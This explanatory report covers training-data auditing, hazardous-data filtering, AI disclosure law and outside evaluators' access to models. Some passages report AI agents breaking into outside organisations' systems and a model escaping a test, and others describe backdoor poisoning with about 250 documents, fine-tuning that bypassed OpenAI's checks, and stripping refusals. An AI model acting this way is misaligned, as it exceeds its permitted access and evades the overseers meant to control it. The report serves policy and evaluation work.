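Stronger methods can detect, somewhat better than chance, whether a text was in a model's training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small models on different parts of a dataset to measure how including each text changes a model. Under normal training conditions, their method scored an AUC below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Few outsiders could afford to do the same for a leading commercial model,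 even if they knew how its developer had trained it.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 less compute-intensive methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The best method had an average score of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed some scores by as much as 0.42, so a careless comparison can still make a poor method look excellent.

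Fine-tuned models seem to reveal much more about their training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method that compares a fine-tuned model with the original where the fine-tuned one predicts the wrong token, and concludes that the privacy risks are substantially greater than researchers had understood. The start-up that trained a model on medical transcripts should therefore test for such leaks itself, since it has the transcripts needed for the test.

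### Why a guess is not proof

A score of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation. Suppose an authors' society tests 1,000 books, of which a developer used 100, and sets the threshold so that the method wrongly flags only 1% of the unused books. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the method will flag about five books that the developer used and nine that it didn't.

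In a real dispute, the society couldn't even establish the 1% figure. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain that doing so would require knowing how the model would have behaved without the book, and outsiders can't retrain the model to find out. Having the weights doesn't remove the uncertainty. *idSCD* (2026) describes a white-box test for the use of a whole dataset, but recommends treating its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

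Publishers can get firmer evidence by marking their work before they post it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news provider adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the provider compares the probability the model assigns to the true number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random numbers. If the model never trained on the article, the true number has at most a 0.5% chance of ranking in the top five. This method can't help anyone whose work the developer collected before they added a number.

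A developer can also disguise its sources. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that membership inference worked much less well when they fine-tuned a model on paraphrased texts, although the model still learned the content. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case about books, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions.

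Reproducing a long passage nearly word for word is much stronger evidence that a model was trained on it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered long passages of some books from commercial models using only their APIs. But a failure to recover a book is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from a dataset that several developers are known to have used. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, but most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part.

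A tester can check for contamination using the order of the test questions. If a model gives a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in any of 999 shuffled orders, it probably trained on the published file. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guarantees of this type cover only the dataset as a whole. The tester would therefore not learn which questions to discard.

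### Taking hazardous text out

Che and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning often restores dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to train out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of the model from the start.

The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of hazardous biology. About 92% of documents passed without further review. In the main stage of training, they deleted all the flagged documents. For a shorter final stage, they compared two filters. The first again deleted every flagged document, or 9.4% of documents. The second passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, and kept those it judged harmless, which reduced deletions to 5% of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing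 power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models did far worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, and no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading rival defence but did not affect the filtered models.

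A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. An attacker with more data and money could also train for longer, although the data collection and test questions used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering doesn't seem to prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, perhaps because neither depends on precise facts. The study also used models that were small by commercial standards and measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

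An outsider with the weights could repeat the fine-tuning attack and confirm that a model lacks knowledge of the topics tested, but not that the developer filtered its training data. The model might lack knowledge of biology because it is small or because its data never contained much. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute this lack of knowledge to the filter because they had trained an otherwise similar model without it. Outside evaluators will seldom have such a model for comparison. The outsider also couldn't tell from the weights what harmless research the filter had removed. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result.

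An auditor with the data could examine the filter directly, preferably by running a second classifier over every document. Reading a random sample would not be enough. If the developer kept 500 million documents and the auditor found nothing hazardous in a random sample of 3,000, the rule of three would still allow for up to 500,000 hazardous documents in the rest.

Sampling is even less useful against poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes. An auditor who read 10,000 of the 500 million documents at random would have a 0.5% chance of seeing any of those 250. An auditor who already suspects a particular trigger phrase can search for it quickly, and the search may also reveal where the documents came from.

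### How much a developer could disclose

| What the developer provides | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | What kinds of sources did the developer use? | Whether a particular text was among them |
| Shares of each language, subject and type of source | Is there little data on something that matters to this user? | Whether a particular text was among them |
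| Controlled search | Did the data contain this test question, book or trigger phrase? | Paraphrases, and anything nobody thought to search for |
| Full inspection, including filters and records | Did the developer filter the data as it described? | Well-hidden poison, and whether this is the data the developer really used |

Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. One is the EU's AI Act, which has applied this requirement to general-purpose models since August 2025, using a template that the European Commission issued that July. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The summary has to name the main public datasets, describe other sources in general terms, and list the top 10% of scraped web domains, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The list may therefore include a national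 newspaper's site but probably not a personal blog.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI offered to the public there. Developers must summarise where their datasets came from, how they cleaned the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning. The copyright disclosure may provide little information, since almost any large collection of web pages includes copyrighted text.

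Percentages would be more useful to some deployers. If a clinic that works mainly in Somali learned that hardly any of the training text was in Somali, it could test the model more thoroughly before relying on it.

In a controlled search, the developer keeps the data and lets outsiders look things up in it. Shi and colleagues' work on OLMo 2 shows how this could be done. They indexed the full training data and looked up every run of 13 tokens in a text, counting the text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of the runs appeared in the data. An evaluator could check test questions the same way, although the search would miss a translated question.

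Full inspection exposes the most personal and copyrighted material, so it would need the strictest security. It would also have to be mostly automated, because someone reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 3,500 years to get through the 550 billion tokens used to train each of O'Brien and colleagues' small models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 a year earlier. The new edition changed some of the questions and companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Companies tended to publish tests of capabilities and risks but reported little about the overlap between training and test data.

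In Stanford CRFM's assessment of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI earned one point on the first 20 questions, which were all about data. OpenAI names its web crawler and tells site owners how to block it, but does not disclose how much data it used, the mix of languages or subjects in the data, or whether any outsider has direct access to it. The assessment came out before AB 2013 took effect, so later editions may find more disclosure.

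### Proving which data was used

All four kinds of disclosure depend on the developer's honesty, because a developer could publish a summary of one dataset and train on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer keeps a record of training, including the data, the code, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. A verifier starts from one saved copy, uses the declared data to repeat the training up to the next copy, and compares the resulting weights with that next copy, allowing for small differences between machines.

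Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random. If the developer lied about 200 segments, the verifier has an 89% chance of catching it, but only a 1% chance if the developer lied about one.

A check that takes less computation is itself a form of membership inference. For a short time after training on a text, a model tends to give it an unusually high probability, so a verifier with weights saved during that time can test whether the developer really used the declared data. Choi and colleagues would also make the developer commit in advance to the source of its random numbers, because a dishonest developer could otherwise choose numbers that serve its purpose, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor. A few hundred extra documents in a single segment could still escape these checks.

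The verifier in this scheme has to see the data and the weights. Later proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing the information behind it, or secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where a verifier can analyse data without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues think both could give evaluators safer access, but that they probably have to become more efficient before they work reliably at scale.

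Proof of which files a developer used would not establish where the files came from or whether anyone had permission to use them, and the developer may not know either. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that web-scale collection often strips out data's origin and the terms attached to it, which makes permission hard to reconstruct once the model exists. A developer that buys data from a broker depends on the broker's records. If a developer trains on the outputs of another company's model, its own model may learn test answers that the other model had memorised, even though the developer never held the original documents.

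A developer that kept its training data can search it for a test question years later, but it may be unable to recover licence terms it never recorded. It therefore has to record those terms when it collects the data, before it has a model for anyone to test.

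## How current laws divide the duties

Current laws rarely mention black-box or white-box access. They require a company, such as the one that trained a model or the one that uses it, to check something. The company can do so only if it has the access the check needs.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers the whole supply chain, with separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, and for AI systems, such as hiring software built on that model. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of hiring software is often a vendor that uses another company's model through an API, so the vendor can have a provider's duties with only black-box access to the model that scores applicants.

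### What the EU asks of model developers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the current duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep documentation of how they trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. They must give businesses that build on the model separate documents, which should provide a good understanding of what the model can and can't do.

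The second set is less detailed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of its data. The list doesn't include test results, so a hiring vendor could learn what kinds of text the developer used but not how the model did on a bias test, unless the developer needs to disclose the result to explain the model's limitations. The duty also doesn't override trade secret protection.

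Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, don't have to prepare either set of documents. This exemption treats the weights as a substitute for documentation, but a business that downloads them still can't see how the developer tested the model or chose its data. The developer must still publish the data summary.

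Developers of the most capable models have further duties and lose the open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They already have the access needed for these checks.

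### Deployers, and deployers who become providers

Article 26 sets the duties of businesses that use "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for filtering job applications. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell the provider about risks they find. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and make sure the data they feed it are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control the logs and the data. If they suspect a serious risk, they must stop using the system.

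An employer can do all of this without seeing the model's weights. It has the applications, the scores and the recruiters, and the Act doesn't require it to look for the cause of a fault. Certain deployers, mainly public bodies and businesses that provide public services, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system. That assessment depends mostly on who will use the system and on whom, which the deployer knows best.

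None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many uses will still fall outside the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

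According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Suppose an employer subscribes to a general office assistant and has it rank job applicants. The employer now has the same duties as a vendor of hiring software, including managing the system's risks, documenting how it works, and showing that it meets the Act's standards for accuracy and data. It has to do this with only the access that an office subscription provides.

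The July amendment is meant to close this gap. The company that supplied the assistant must give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". This is one of the few legal provisions that grant access along with a duty.

However, the supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use would be enough. An employer that ignores that sentence still becomes a provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, but it has no right to the documents.

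The exception is defensible. A company that sells an office assistant never offered to support hiring, and it would be odd to make it open its system to every customer who breaks the terms. The employer could buy software meant for hiring instead. This works as long as some suppliers support such uses. If they all exclude high-risk uses in their terms, the exception effectively bans adapting general tools for high-risk work, and employers who don't read the terms will break that ban without knowing.

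A vendor that builds hiring software on another company's model is in a better position, because the Act requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The Act allows no opt-out and does not exempt developers of open-source general-purpose models. But the two companies write the agreement themselves, so a small vendor may have to accept whatever a large developer offers. The AI Office's planned model contract terms, if it produces them, will be voluntary.

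### When a modifier counts as a developer

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model could be treated as the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change is large, as measured by **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even then, the modifier has to document only the modification and the new data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

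A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the start-up that supplies the hospital fine-tuned an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of medical transcripts. The fine-tuning took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold for becoming a provider of the model is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which is 50,000 times what the start-up used.

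Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fallback thresholds apply to those who can't be expected to know or estimate it. The European Commission (2025) sets these at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The start-up's fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, far below the true threshold of 2.1 × 10^24, though the start-up would still be about 800 times below the fallback. Because the fallback is lower, a modifier can't escape a duty by failing to ask about the original's compute.

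Compute is easy to measure, and a company knows it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite research on methods for improving a finished model. Most of the methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They also cite a study in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning API to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions without triggering OpenAI's checks. In another study, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. All of this could happen with far less than a third of the original training compute.

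In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that compute and model size are poor proxies for most harms. They would regulate uses and effects.

Williams and colleagues wrote before the guidelines came out, and they compare three ways of dealing with modifiers.

The first is to regulate modifiers directly, for instance by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. Only the modifier knows what it changed, and without such rules it could undo safeguards that the law had required the developer to install. This is difficult because there are so many modifiers, ranging from individuals to multinationals. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using a Microsoft service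 that allows modification rose from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Rules that a multinational could easily follow could stop a small firm from modifying models, and a firm that fine-tunes through an API may be unable to find or fix the damage it does.

The second option is to make the original developer deal with the risk in advance. Developers are few and well funded. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API can inspect the customer's data, refuse some of it, and test the result, but it can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. The earlier objections also apply here, because the developer may become too restrictive and the regulator may be unable to step in if the developer's precautions fail.

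Third, governments could clarify how accident law applies to modifiers, or publish voluntary guidance, without passing new rules. This would keep regulation narrow but may not be enough for serious risks. Williams and colleagues would combine elements of all three options.

The EU has in effect chosen the second option for models, since its threshold exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes one. A start-up whose product counts as high-risk would still have a system provider's duties, so the gap mainly concerns those who publish or sell a modified model for no particular use. A rule could require anyone who distributes a modified version of one of the most capable models to compare its refusals before and after the change, regardless of how much compute they used. Like the present threshold, this rule wouldn't reach anonymous attackers.

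### The Commission's power to look inside

A regulator that depends on documents has to trust the company that wrote them. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information isn't sufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

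The original wording mentioned access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This left room for a developer to argue that an API was enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, explicitly lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

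The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This helps against providers who recognise an audit and tamper with the answers. The developer still knows that an evaluation is under way, because the Commission must send a request that gives its reasons, but it may not learn which questions matter. The list doesn't name training data, but employee-level access could include it, and the Commission could also request it as information.

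An expert who evaluates a model for the Commission must be independent of the developer. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert and the developer have had in the past 12 months. These rules may be awkward to apply, because many people with experience testing these models got it by working with developers.

The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission calls informal talks with developers the "first tool of choice" (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). If talks aren't enough, it can use its formal powers, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover and orders to withdraw a model.

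The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

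The first hard case concerns unreleased models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its use. If the Act is read as excluding unreleased models, the Commission could have employee-level access to a released model but no right to examine the unreleased one that broke into those systems.

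By November the Commission had asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. The newsletter, published by an organisation that campaigns for stricter AI rules, also describes an open letter whose signatories urge EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the capacity to verify developers' compute and test results. The Commission therefore seems to have the right to look inside a model but not to have used it much yet. Information requests alone leave it dependent on the companies' own accounts.

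### California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover those models.

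Under SB 53, the developer has the access it needs to carry out its duties, while the state has much less. The law doesn't require developers to admit outside evaluators, and it gives California no power like the European Commission's to demand a model's weights. The state relies on reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days, on a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and on protection for employees who report dangers. Protecting employees is a sensible substitute for access, since a safety researcher inside the company can see things a regulator can't, but it works only if an employee notices a problem and is willing to risk their career to report it.

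New York's RAISE Act follows a similar plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments the next year brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Neither state's law imposes duties on businesses that only use a model or fine-tune it lightly.

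Colorado's law covers decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan. The 2024 version would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature replaced it in 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. Under the new law, developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and what its known limitations are. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

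The employer with the hiring model can do most of this. It can tell a rejected applicant that software scored her application and what information it used, and it can have a recruiter read the application again. It can't explain why the model gave her 64 rather than 70, because it doesn't know and the developer's documents will describe only the system in general. The duty fits the employer's access if the new law only asks for the system's role in the decision, but not if courts come to expect the actual reason for the score.

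The change also removed the duty to test for bias, so Colorado now requires vendors to help employers but doesn't require anyone to run the test. New York City's audit law puts that duty on employers without requiring vendors to help. Colorado employers still have a reason to test, because ordinary discrimination law applies and the 2026 law divides fault between employer and vendor.

All three laws face federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies must still comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it. In July 2026, the software industry was still asking Congress to override state AI laws, as BSA's letter to the Senate shows.

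### Users who can't see inside their tools

Two older areas of American regulation bind businesses that rely on tools they can't inspect.

In health care, a 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids hospitals and other health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. Since May 2025, they have also had to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

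Hospitals often lack the information from outside the model, such as the developer's documentation, that they need to find out what goes into a tool. The health department accounts for this in its explanation of the rule by lowering its expectations. A hospital that has reason to suspect a tool should look for public information about it or ask the developer. The department may judge whether the effort was reasonable by considering the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it, and whether it has a procedure for evaluating tools. A large teaching hospital that never asked would be in more trouble than a rural clinic that asked and got no answer.

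This rule is close to the duty to obtain evidence before use, which depends very little on access. Its weakness is that the clinic may keep using the tool. The rule doesn't require the developer to reply, so if the developer ignores every letter, hundreds of hospitals can make reasonable efforts and learn nothing.

The rule also suits formulas better than language models. Someone can read a kidney-function formula's list of inputs and see that it includes the patient's race. The hospital's note-writing model takes in a whole conversation, from which it may pick up age, sex and national origin without a separate input for any of them. A list of inputs won't reveal whether the notes leave out symptoms reported through an interpreter. To find out, the hospital would have to compare notes with recordings, which it can do. The general ban on discrimination may well cover such omissions, but it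 is less clear whether the hospital has a duty to search for them.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to apply the same principles to models they bought as to those they built. The regulators recognised that vendors might not reveal their code, so they said a bank should get evidence from the vendor of how the model was designed and tested. The bank should also test how the model's results change when the inputs change, compare the results with another model's, and check its predictions against what later happened. Finally, it should have a plan for operating without the model.

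These checks can reveal a lot. Suppose a vendor's model predicts that 3% of a bank's 2,000 borrowers will default, or 60 people, and 96 do. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6, so the result is more than four standard deviations above the prediction. The bank can tell from its own records that something is wrong, but not whether the vendor trained the model on unsuitable data or a shock such as a local factory closing made defaults rise together. It can still stop using the model for new loans while it asks the vendor.

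Banks can get some of the information they need through contracts. In 2023 guidance, the main federal bank regulators said that using an outside company doesn't reduce a bank's own responsibility, and they advised banks to negotiate rights to information and audits. Under the guidance, a bank that can't get what it needs should work out what it doesn't know and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the bank may have to choose another supplier. Regulators can enforce this indirectly because they examine banks regularly. A bank can also tell a vendor that no American bank will be able to buy the product without this information, an argument that a single hospital or employer can't make.

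The approach is weakest for the newest tools. When regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new version. A bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers still has to manage the risk, but with less instruction on how. Reed and colleagues report a similar difficulty in Britain, where a review for the financial regulator found that it may be hard to identify anyone with meaningful control over the outcome once firms delegate work to AI agents.

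### Where duties and access fit

| Rule | Who must act | What they need | Do they have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | White-box access and training records | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Logs, inputs, staff to oversee the system | Yes, as far as they control them |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Deployers who become providers | Documentation and access for testing | Not if the supplier has ruled out high-risk use |
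| EU one-third guideline | Very few modifiers | The model before and after the change | Yes, but most have no duty |
| AI Act, Articles 91–92 | The Commission | Anything up to an employee's access | Yes, if it asks |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Large developers | White-box access | Yes, but the states can't easily check |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developers to inform, deployers to explain | Documentation, records of decisions | Mostly, but not the reason for a score |
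| Health-care rule | Hospitals and other health providers | Knowledge of a tool's inputs | Only if the developer discloses them |
| Bank guidance | Banks | Vendors' evidence, the bank's own results | Partly, through contracts |

Duties most clearly match the ability to inspect in Articles 55 and 26, where the developer tests the model and the deployer monitors its use. There are two cases where they most clearly don't match. An employer that turns an office assistant into a hiring tool has duties it may be unable to carry out, while a company that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model and publishes the result can test it but usually has no duty under the model rules. Lawmakers could fix the second mismatch by changing a threshold. The first is harder to fix, because someone would have to make suppliers share information about uses they have forbidden, or stop employers from using the tool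 in those ways.

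## Giving outside evaluators the access they lack

EU law lets the European Commission demand access to a developer's systems, but outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio see only what the developer agrees to show them. A developer can share much of its access, so an evaluator's lack of access is a poor reason to leave the checking to the developer, provided the access can be shared safely.

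### How much is enough

Charnock and colleagues separate three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. The table lists the main items at each level.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, including to helpful-only versions and copies saved during training; the raw chain of thought; filters switched off on request | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, a choice of loss function, the filters themselves |
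| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, hazardous topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how well the filters work | How the developer ran its own tests, settings for connected tools | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No more required | More than 20 business days |
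| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels are meant to clarify the word "appropriate" in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators appropriate access, information and time. According to the code, this could mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but it doesn't define these terms. Charnock and colleagues match the three phrases to their three levels, in that order. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply.

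Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only models in the lowest level partly by inference from the code, which requires signatories to let outsiders study the version of a released model with the fewest safety measures, along with its chain of thought. They argue that sharing the same things before release would cost about as much and be about as risky, so evaluators should have them then too. The security risk seems about the same, although a leak before release would also tell competitors what is coming.

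Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six working days. An evaluator could have had everything else in the AL1 column and still have fallen short of its time requirement. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run tests they already have, because they can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

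Developers can reasonably object to the longer period because a model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators finish testing a version nobody will release. Evaluators could start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, but they would then need access twice.

Evaluators need time, information and access to the model, and more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, token probabilities let an evaluator who is short of time get a more precise result from fewer queries. But an evaluator with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and even the full training dataset may not help someone with only query access find a backdoor.

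In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers. They knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Inspecting a model without taking it away

A developer can offer white-box methods through an API that runs them on its own servers, so evaluators never receive the weights. An evaluator might send 5,000 prompts and ask for the activations at one layer, or upload a probe and get back only its results.

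Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of activations by a fixed grid of weights to get a score for every token it could write next. The list is usually much shorter than the vocabulary, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with two activations, *a* and *b*, and three tokens, the scores might be *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Anyone who saw enough sets of scores would notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and could conclude that the list has only two activations. A developer can reduce this leak by rounding the probabilities or showing only the highest few, but the evaluator then loses some useful precision.

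Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, using its machines. This gives them access to documents and to the people who wrote them.

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. It uses a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a digital fingerprint of the code it is running. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, then the developer loads the weights and the evaluator loads the test questions. Only the agreed results come out. An evaluator could use this to test a model on sensitive questions about weapons without showing the questions to the developer.

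To use a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights. The developer can't later match this code to different weights. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof that the answers came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

| Method | What an evaluator can establish | Main costs and gaps |
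|---|---|---|
| API with access to internals | How the model responds to attacks, probes and fine-tuning | The evaluator has to trust that the right model is running; some design details may leak |
| Work on site | What the developer's records show and how its staff follow procedures | Staff time, screening and supervision; the developer may see what the evaluator looks at |
| Secure enclave | That agreed code ran on the supplied model and test | Awkward for very large models; both sides have to trust the chip |
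| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model produced a given result | Heavy computation; no evidence that the test was a good one |

Enclaves are inefficient at scale and still need all the parties to be online at once, according to Charnock and colleagues. For now, the practical choices are APIs and on-site work. These are also better for open-ended investigation, because evaluators can use an enclave or a proof only for questions already written as programs.

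### What a developer risks

Deeper access gives evaluators information that could do damage if misused. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals learns how to do it and has a record of the method that someone could steal. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and even an honest one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

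The most detailed attempt to map these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
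- compromised login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

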